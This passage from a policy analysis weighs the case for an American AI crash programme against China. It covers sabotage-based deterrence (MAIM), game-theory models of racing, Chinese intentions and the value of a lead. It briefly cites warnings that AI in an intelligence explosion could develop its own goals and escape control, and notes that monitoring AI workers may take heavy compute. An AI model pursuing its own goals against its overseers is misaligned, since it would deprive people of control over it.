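Oscar Delaney later put numbers on the forecast in the IAPS review of the debate. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gave a 60 percent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The first figure looks high, because there is little evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. Lowering it to 40 percent brings the total down to 14 percent, which is still a large risk for a programme meant to make the country safer.

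The recommendation depends on what one thinks would happen otherwise. Delaney compares a nuclear war triggered by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. Someone who thinks researchers need many more years to make superintelligence safe might accept some risk of war to gain that time, while someone who expects them to make it safe without a slowdown would have much less reason to.

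### What deterrence needs

A threat deters only if the other side can recognise what would trigger it, believes it would be carried out and expects it to work. The other side must also expect to be better off if it complies.

| Requirement | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A visible red line | A missile launch, which satellites and radar detect within minutes | A gradual move to automated research inside private data centres |
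| A credible threat | Retaliation by a country that has just lost cities | A peacetime attack on a nuclear power |
| A means that works | A few surviving warheads are enough | Sabotage has to stop or long delay a project that its owner can restart |
| A reward for restraint | No nuclear attack | A rival that also holds back, which is hard to check |

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment, since an attacker may win the battle but would lose its cities afterwards. MAIM is meant to work mainly by denial, which means convincing a state that its project will fail. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses Cold War logic. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

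Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and think it answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's objections. MAIM doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike, since the saboteur acts first. It also doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, because a developer that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to start them.

That is a good reply, but it makes MAIM depend heavily on sabotage working. Let *V* be the value a state puts on winning, *K* the cost of its project and *p* the chance that sabotage defeats it. The state still races if

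(1 − *p*) × *V* > *K*

If winning is worth 20 times what the project costs, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. If winning is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Advocates of racing place a very high value on winning, so they should be the hardest to deter this way.

The danger of escalation makes deterrence easier. Suppose racing also brings a 2 percent chance of a war that would do ten times as much harm as winning would do good. In the first example, sabotage would then need to succeed only 75 percent of the time to deter racing, but most of the deterrence would come from fear of war. David Abecassis raises this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He thinks sabotage could delay a project but not guarantee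 its failure, so MAIM would have to rely on threats of wider punishment, which are more likely to escalate.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state has little reason to give in to the threat. It loses its programme whether it stops or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help without stopping every project. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could push a state towards safer ones, and a state that insisted on racing would have to spend money and time on defences.

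That answer works only if a state that chooses the safer methods can expect its rival not to sabotage it. If China would sabotage a cautious American project as well as a reckless one, the threat of sabotage gives the United States no reason to be cautious.

### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

A rival can count American chips and still misjudge what the Americans are doing with them. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons for this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

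- **Misleading signs.** Chips and data centres are easier to observe than new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.
- **Speed.** A breakthrough could come and go before an intelligence service had confirmed it.
- **Dispersion.** At least a dozen American laboratories build advanced models, and many work at several sites.
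- **Spying itself.** The access a spy needs to monitor a project is much the same as the access needed to steal from it, so the target can't tell which is happening. States would also have good reason to spread false information that made their AI look weaker.

A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. The second mistake may be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 percent of the large projects an intelligence service watches are real bids. The service recognises 90 percent of those and wrongly raises the alarm about 10 percent of the others. Of every 1,000 projects, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so about two in three alarms are false.

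Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it.

The reply's first point is only partly right. Poor intelligence would frighten governments under any policy, but a government that has promised to attack when it sees certain signs is under more pressure to act on a false alarm. The second point depends on how early a rival would notice. Anthropic and METR both had access to internal data and still disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so Chinese intelligence would probably be unsure too.

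#### Where to draw the line

AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state can approach a red line in steps too small to justify an attack. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. It isn't obvious whether a rival should act when AI also chooses the experiments, when humans only approve the results, or when nobody checks them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. They also argue that if a state misunderstood the limits, a first minor act of sabotage would make them clearer.

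The comparison with the power grid makes the threat of sabotage look like a better deterrent than it is. Everyone would know if the grid went down, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond, and that uncertainty can deter. With AI, a rival may also be unsure whether the act it wants to deter has happened, which mostly causes mistakes.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis points out that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular. States are supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, yet they need to see inside the projects to know when to carry out the threat. Spying can provide the initial information, since security at most laboratories is still weak. Spying stops being an option as security improves, and tight security is one of the main reasons for having a crash programme.

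Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. Satellite images can show chip factories and data centres, as Epoch's estimate for Horinger showed. But enforcing this line would mean stopping advanced AI altogether and losing its benefits. American companies would also be well past any such line by late 2026.

### Whether sabotage would work

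Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a developer that notices an attack ten days after it corrupts a run can go back to an earlier copy and lose about ten days. A subtler attack that went unnoticed until the end of a 100-day run would set the developer back just over three months. Cancelling a lead of 6.5 months would take two such attacks in a row.

Malware that destroys hardware has a mixed record. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many buildings, come in several designs and belong to different companies, so their owners could probably switch most of them off before an attack spread.

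Physical destruction lasts longer, but China would have to destroy a great deal. The present lead of 6.5 months is worth a fourfold advantage in compute by the Institute for Progress's conversion, so China would need to destroy about three quarters of US training compute to offset it. Losing Colossus 2 would remove only about 4 percent of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho projected for the United States by the end of 2027. The United States would also keep its existing models, so the lead would shrink only as its next models were delayed.

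This supports Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who doubt that either country could hit hundreds of sites without nuclear weapons. The IAPS review does mention that exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States could damage most of the sites at once. The electromagnetic pulse would burn out electronics and power grids across the country and might set AI back by years. But American leaders would be very unlikely to treat that as a limited attack on AI.

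Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underrate how vulnerable the industry is. The best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. Powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take effort away from research.

They have a stronger case against a merged project on one guarded campus than against separate companies with many sites.

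Sabotage can also be useful to a rival that only wants to stay close. A six-month delay would nearly close the gap for China, but it would do little for Russia, which is much further behind. According to the reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, theft of the weights is arguably a form of sabotage too, because it also narrows the gap. Delaney adds in a review that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely say it had. American commanders might then hesitate to use the model in weapons or military planning, even if training had finished on time.

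Repeated sabotage may slow the race rather than stop it. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises about advanced AI, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other, but both keep making progress. He has not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

### Who would believe the threat?

The attacks that China could most plausibly carry out are also the least likely to stop the programme. States already spy on each other and break into each other's networks, so a threat to disrupt a training run is believable. Missile strikes on Texas would do much more damage, but American leaders could reasonably doubt that China would risk nuclear war by launching them.

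Even cyberattacks carry some of that risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States might also deter China from attempting sabotage by promising severe retaliation and protecting its data centres. Mazarr argues that an attack could also come too late, because a state that had already reached superintelligence might be able to prevent it.

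Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be self-defence against a country seeking total dominance. Attacking a data centre seems outrageous now, but they think this could change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. A state could also show its resolve gradually, starting with small acts of sabotage.

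The economist Thomas Schelling described how such a threat could work between nuclear powers. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* retells Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to start a fire that would kill them both, but each can make an accident more likely. China might similarly deter the United States with a cyberattack that created only a small risk of war. This makes the threat more believable than its critics allow, but only because nobody fully controls what happens after the attack.

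### Two hard cases

#### A new method on ordinary hardware

If a laboratory discovered a method that needed a hundredth of the usual compute, a project that would have filled a site the size of Colossus 2 would need only about 12,000 H100-equivalents, which it could spread across several commercial data centres. A country with 27 million H100-equivalents would have room for more than 2,000 such projects. A rival would have no special building or unusual power demand to look for, and no obvious target to bomb.

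MAIM fails in this case, and so does Abecassis's earlier red line unless governments are willing to restrict quite small amounts of compute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted verification to help once advanced AI needs less compute, but Arnold points out that those tools don't yet exist and might arrive too late. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their compute concentrated even if they no longer needed to, but a country trying to hide a breakthrough would have a strong incentive to break that agreement.

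The case is less alarming if the method only reduces the computing power needed for training. Running millions of automated researchers would still take a lot of chips, and a rival might find the same method within months. The method would affect deterrence mainly by removing the warning. China has a particular reason to look for such methods because it is short of chips, so the United States could be the one surprised.

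#### A state that protects its sites first

A state could also build hardened data centres, disconnect them from outside networks and hide as much of the work as possible before it tried to automate its research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would be slow and expensive. If the state also refused inspections and ignored milder sabotage, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

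Those steps are the weak point of deterrence by sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a stand-off based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Chinese leaders would also know that their chance to act was disappearing. A buried data centre would probably take at least two years to build, so they might have about that long to decide whether to attack.

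Protecting AI models is poor evidence of hostile intentions, because states have many other reasons to do it. Security level 5 would keep Chinese spies away from the weights, but it would also keep out Chinese observers and saboteurs. Delaney accepts that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should therefore want the United States not to pursue level 5. Few American officials are likely to leave their most valuable models open to theft to reassure Beijing.

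Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that both disperse and protect their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry. If both countries protected their data centres this way, neither could gain much from an early attack, but if only the leader did, the follower would lose its means of sabotage and have only a promise in return. Mazarr is less worried about this imbalance because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one side could suddenly dominate. If automated research sped up quickly, his plan would be much riskier.

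### What governments did in 2026

Iran provided the clearest evidence that data centres are easy to damage. On March 1, 2026, its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. It was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Amazon divides its services in the Emirates among three groups of data centres so that customers can carry on if one fails. The attack knocked out two of the three, and water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

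Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The sites hit in the war were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). A few cheap weapons can therefore put a large data centre out of use for at least half a year.

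But Iran was already at war and was not enforcing MAIM. It said it had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military work there. Its targets were just across the Gulf, in small countries without nuclear weapons. A Chinese strike on Texas would have to travel much farther and would be against a far more dangerous enemy.

American leaders don't talk as if they expect sabotage to stop them. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The next day, a reporter asked Trump about slowing down, and he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). If the threat of sabotage already restrained Washington, a president would have good reason not to describe AI as a contest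 that one country wins outright.

Mazarr found in 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking along MAIM's lines. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Successful covert sabotage might stay secret, so the public record can't rule it out. But a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly threatened to attack the other's data centres if it automates AI research.

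Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials see superintelligence as an imminent danger, and they could still be right. But by then, a crash programme might already have built the protected sites that make sabotage difficult.

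## What kind of race a crash programme would start

If China neither attacks nor sabotages an American crash programme, it still has to decide whether to race as well. Many people call the likely result an arms race, a term that covers situations requiring opposite policies.

In an arms race, states build up their military power quickly in response to each other. The term describes what they do, not why they do it, so a government can't decide whether to join a race from the label alone. Lawfare objects that "race" also implies a finish line, and that competition in AI has none. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line of sorts, which is one reason advocates of racing rely on the idea so heavily.

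A security dilemma is one common cause of arms races. One state arms for its own safety, another sees a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe although neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. This is a serious difficulty with AI, since the same data centre can train a medical model or one that plans cyberattacks. States can ease the dilemma by choosing measures that are visibly defensive.

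In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. The trust dilemma is also called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

An agreement to hold back fails in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone can punish cheating, because each side gains by cheating even if the other is honest. If nobody can punish it, racing is the sensible choice. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat an honest partner, so they mostly need good evidence about each other. A crash programme may be the right response to a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it could destroy an agreement that both sides wanted.

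### One number that changes the game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between developing AGI cautiously and racing to build it. The first to build it gets a payoff of 10 and the second gets 2. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that races against a cautious rival has a 90 percent chance. If the winner raced, both countries lose *c*, the expected damage from accidents, loss of control and war.

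If both countries are cautious, each gets 6 on average. If only one races, it gets 9.2 − 0.9*c* and the cautious country gets 2.8 − 0.9*c*. If both race, each gets 6 − *c*.

| Harm *c* | If the rival is cautious | If the rival races | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Caution 6, racing 6.5 | Caution 0.1, racing 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | Caution 6, racing 4.7 | Caution −1.7, racing 1 | Trust dilemma |
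| 40 | Caution 6, racing −26.8 | Caution −33.2, racing −34 | Caution is always best |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when *c* reaches about 3.6. When *c* is above 32, a country does best to be cautious even if its rival races, because the cautious country still has a one in ten chance of winning and preventing the harm.

These thresholds depend on how much better it is to come first. With *G* as the gap between first and second place and *w* as the chance that a racer beats a cautious rival, the trust dilemma begins at

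*c* = *G* × (*w* − 0.5) / *w*

With a 90 percent chance, that is 44 percent of the gap. If the country that comes second recovers quickly and gets 6 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 1.8. If its leaders think coming second means subjugation, and value it at −10, the threshold rises to 8.9. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

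Doubts about whether a lead would last or bring decisive power are therefore also reasons to expect a trust dilemma.

A trust dilemma can still end in a race. When *c* is 5, a country should hold back only if it is at least 68 percent sure that its rival will too. When *c* is 8, it needs to be only 38 percent sure. A government that sees a 50 percent chance of China racing should therefore race when *c* is 5 and hold back when *c* is 8.

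### What the published models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), analyses nearly the same game. The main difference is that both countries suffer the harm if either one races, even if the cautious one wins. With the numbers above, this lowers the threshold for a trust dilemma from 3.6 to 3.2. It also means caution is never the best response to a rival that races, however large the harm, because the harm will happen anyway.

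The report's model gives a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from racing exceeds the harm, and a trust dilemma, which is a kind of coordination game, if it doesn't. The report's title mentions only one of these results.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again every round until one of them builds AGI. If a country races, its rival notices and both race from then on. Suppose racing doesn't change what the countries earn along the way. Their formula then implies that mutual caution can last if

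*c* > 3.2 × chance that AGI arrives in the current round

If that chance is 10 percent, a harm of only 0.32 is enough to keep both countries cautious, because a country that cheats gains one round's advantage, which probably won't win the race, and then faces a rival that is racing too. If the chance is 90 percent, the harm has to exceed 2.9, nearly as much as in a game played once. Restraint is therefore easiest to establish while AGI still seems far away.

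This result assumes that the rival detects cheating within one round and that the cheater keeps no head start once the rival responds. The second assumption would fail in an intelligence explosion, where an early advantage grows.

Another RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each intensify competition. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. In both RAND models, a shared danger is the main reason for restraint.

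Katzke and Futerman argue from the advocates' own premises that the race is a trust dilemma. If superintelligence could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, it could also overwhelm the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The worst possible harm therefore grows with the prize. In the game above, doubling both *G* and *c* also doubles the threshold, so higher stakes alone don't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

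The weakness of this argument is that *c* depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how bad it would be, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely losing control is. They add the risks of war and of tyranny at home, which raise *c*, but a reader who thinks all three risks are tiny can still regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

A simpler game gives a sense of how small the risk would have to be. Suppose both countries can stop altogether, in which case each gets nothing. A country that builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if it keeps control, and loses *D* if it doesn't. With *P* as the chance that it loses control, building pays against a rival that has stopped only if

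*P* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of disaster is enough to make stopping worthwhile. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is enough. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to China, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. Fear of a Chinese victory is a reason to race only if China is likely to build superintelligence too.

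*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a pause of this kind and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the earlier game becomes a trust dilemma if a catastrophe is about three times as bad as coming second instead of first. The model also accounts for one country's lead over the other, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

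The model has four possible outcomes: both countries pause; both race; either both pausing or both racing can be stable, depending on trust; or the leader pauses while the follower races. A race is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less and when there is moderate uncertainty about who would succeed.

The best argument for racing from these models is that the follower might race even if the leader does not. Suppose the United States would win 80 percent of the time at equal effort, and racing multiplies either country's odds by nine, as before. The United States would then prefer to match China's caution once *c* passed 1.4, but China would prefer to match American caution only once *c* passed 5.7, because it has much more to gain by racing. At a harm of 5, two equal countries would face a trust dilemma, but here China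 would prefer to race if the United States held back. This assumes that China could improve its chances that much with a small fraction of American compute.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a pause now, but argue that people increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be. They cite open letters from researchers and polls in which most Americans support delaying superintelligence. These are useful evidence of what researchers and the American public think, but the outcome depends on what a few officials in Washington and Beijing believe.

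### Companies and mistaken leaders

Two-player games treat each country as a single decision-maker, but Amadori and colleagues argue that the current race to AGI is mainly among American companies. A company bears only part of the harm it might cause, so racing can make sense for its managers even when it doesn't make sense for their country.

Several companies are harder to trust than one government. If China is watching five American laboratories, and each is independently 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. That is less than the 68 percent China would need in the example where *c* is 5. A merger could help by giving Beijing a single project to watch, but a secret merger would make that project much harder to see.

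Leaders can also misjudge *c*. If the true harm is 5 but both governments think it is 3, both race and each gets 1 instead of 6. A mistake by one government is enough to make both race. If Washington believes the harm is 3, it races whatever China does. Beijing may know that the harm is 5, but it gets 1 by racing and −1.7 by holding back, so it races too. An observer who saw both countries racing might mistakenly conclude that they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

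Because AI progress is hard to observe, governments can also misjudge who is ahead. Each could believe it is falling behind or, as Rendall and colleagues warn, each could enter a crisis confident of winning.

### Is China already racing?

China's official plans concentrate on using AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Robots are a particular priority because China is strong in manufacturing and already makes many of the parts. Chinese companies also work hard to make models cheap to run, largely because they are short of chips.

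Beijing's targets support this account. It wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). Neither target requires a Chinese company to build AGI first. In January 2026 Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and asked for a whole-of-nation effort, but he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). Earlier spending had left some data centres with unused computing power, which a government in a desperate race for AGI would probably soon put to use.

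Political control matters to Beijing too. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that officials want AI used at every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it keeps loosening its restrictions on chip sales to China.

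Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the official plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, wants to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. He described this goal at an event that local authorities co-hosted and senior Beijing officials attended, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. But he also suggested that China's advantage may lie in smaller models that handle everyday tasks reliably.

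Some of this work aims directly at the loop that could produce an intelligence explosion. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), told employees in July 2026 that it would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, according to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The project would come with billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

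The best evidence of official interest is the Chinese government's reaction to Mythos, Anthropic's model that can find security flaws in software automatically. Mint reports that the government was alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match the model, and that Z.AI said in August that it had done so. In September China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering".

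Chinese officials take the dangers seriously. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Some readers think the article expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. But it suggests that people close to the leadership are thinking about a large *c*.

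The evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to stay close behind the United States and that Chinese companies want to build AGI. Chan's description of official goals still fits the published plans, but the response to Mythos suggests that Beijing will try to match a specific American capability once it looks threatening. None of this amounts to a Chinese crash programme for AGI. A secret one may exist, though it would have to compete for scarce chips with companies and projects that the government openly supports.

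### Where the idea of a race came from

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues have studied how American technology companies used those fears, and one of the four summarised the findings for Transformer.

Companies soon used the story to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has since used the race to AGI to argue against some copyright rules. Defence contractors used the story to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and companies that had warned about China, including Palantir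 and Scale AI, won large contracts.

The idea of a race specifically to AGI became influential after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. The Biden administration used the race to justify stricter controls on chip exports, and the Trump administration has used it to justify deregulation.

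Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that American actors almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence. That seems right about the story's origins, but it is a less reliable guide to China's present intentions. A story that was wrong in 2018 could have become partly true by late 2026, and Chinese companies' work on self-improving AI suggests that it has.

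### How an American programme could create the race

A crash programme could lead China to race by changing how much Beijing values being first. Suppose Chinese leaders expect most of AI's benefits to come from wide use, so they value being first at 7 and second at 5. The harm *c* is 3, and racing lowers China's payoff by a further 1 because it diverts scarce chips from other work. If the United States races, China gets 2.5 by staying cautious and 2 by racing, so it stays cautious.

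Now suppose China concludes from the American programme that the advocates are right and the values are 10 and 2. China would still get 2 by racing but would expect only 0.1 from caution, so it would race. The American payoff would fall from 6.5 to 3, so the United States would lose more than half the value of its programme by convincing China of the reasons for it.

American statements and spending would both help to change Beijing's mind. Chinese officials can dismiss a company's claims about superintelligence as marketing, but it would be harder for them to dismiss a programme costing the American government hundreds of billions of dollars. Chinese laboratories could also cite the programme when asking their own government for money, much as American companies have cited China.

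China's chip industry provides a precedent. American export controls slowed China's AI, but they also helped start what Chan describes as a "Manhattan Project-like" drive for self-sufficiency in chips. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, and a lab in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, although commercial use is probably years away.

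The United States has overestimated a rival's progress before. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists came to think they had rushed largely because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The German army had concluded in 1942 that it could not get a bomb in time to affect the war. *Safety Features* recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on finding out how far China has really got, partly because Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past.

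The "missile gap" is a closer parallel, because the rival responded. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the Americans. The Soviets had other reasons to build them, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so the American build-up explains only part of theirs.

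Advocates can reply that China will start racing anyway once AGI looks close. Aschenbrenner expects the Communist Party to start taking AGI seriously, and Beijing's response to Mythos makes that more plausible. If China is going to race in two years whatever the United States does, holding back now would waste part of the American lead without preventing a race.

That reply is strong if one is confident that China will race. But China's response to Mythos also suggests that its policy depends partly on what Americans build. If a crash programme raised the chance of a Chinese race from, say, 30 to 80 percent, the programme would have caused most of that risk. In the example where *c* is 5, Washington should hold back if the chance is 30 percent and race if it is 80. After starting the programme, US officials could cite China's response as proof that they had been right to start it.

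## Whether a lead buys safety and who would control the winner

Advocates of a crash programme answer the charge that racing is reckless by arguing that a country far ahead can stop to make its AI safe, which it could not do with a rival close behind. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) gives this as one of his main reasons for wanting a large American lead.

He wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead during an intelligence explosion. The country might delay the next system by six months, or move much of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no time for this, while a two-year lead might be enough.

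Precautions can use up a lead even without a pause. Aschenbrenner suggests that a project may need as much compute to monitor its AI workers as to run them. That would halve the compute left for research, a loss of about three months by the Institute for Progress's conversion.

For a lead to buy safety, four conditions have to hold:

- The lead is real, and the leader knows roughly how long it is.
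- The lead survives theft.
- The leader is willing to slow down.
- The extra months are enough to solve the problem.

### Spending a lead of uncertain length

Aschenbrenner's two-year lead is nearly four times the present American lead of about 6.5 months. A six-month delay would use up almost all of the present lead.

The leader also can't be sure how far ahead it is. Suppose it believes it is six months ahead, with a standard error of three months. That is a reasonable margin, since published estimates for public models run from about three months to ten, and either side may have better models that it hasn't released. If the errors follow a bell curve and the rival keeps working, then after the leader spends *x* months on safety,

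chance that the rival is ahead = Φ((*x* − 6) / 3)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the leader spends three months, the chance is about 16 percent. If it spends six, the chance is 50 percent.

| Standard error | Chance that the rival is ahead after three months | Months the leader can spend at a 5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1% | 4.4 |
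| 2 months | 7% | 2.7 |
| 3 months | 16% | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 23% | None |

All four leaders expect to be six months ahead, but the one with the worst information can't afford to spend anything.

Each month of delay also adds more to the chance of falling behind than the month before. With a standard error of three months, the first month adds about 2.5 percentage points, the second 4 and the third 7. Suppose each month of safety work cuts the risk of losing control of the AI by 5 points. A leader that thinks falling behind is as bad as losing control would then stop after two months, while one that thinks losing control is twice as bad would continue for four.

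Better intelligence about China would therefore make safety measures easier to adopt. A pause may also shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models. If they advance at 70 percent of their usual pace when no new American models appear, a three-month pause would shorten the lead by only about two months.

### Would the leader slow down, and would it help?

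Theft could make a pause pointless. *Situational Awareness* describes officials who see warning signs and consider delaying the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Everyone's safety would then depend on China's precautions as well as the leading country's.

Companies have strong reasons not to slow down. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single American project wouldn't face competition from other American companies, but it would still be competing with China.

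A government that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on a crash programme because it believes a few months could decide the country's future would be reluctant to give up those months by pausing over a danger that experts dispute. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if America builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it goes ahead.

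The evidence from Washington isn't encouraging. Trump put staying ahead first when he replied to the industry's call for a slowdown, and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern for alignment.

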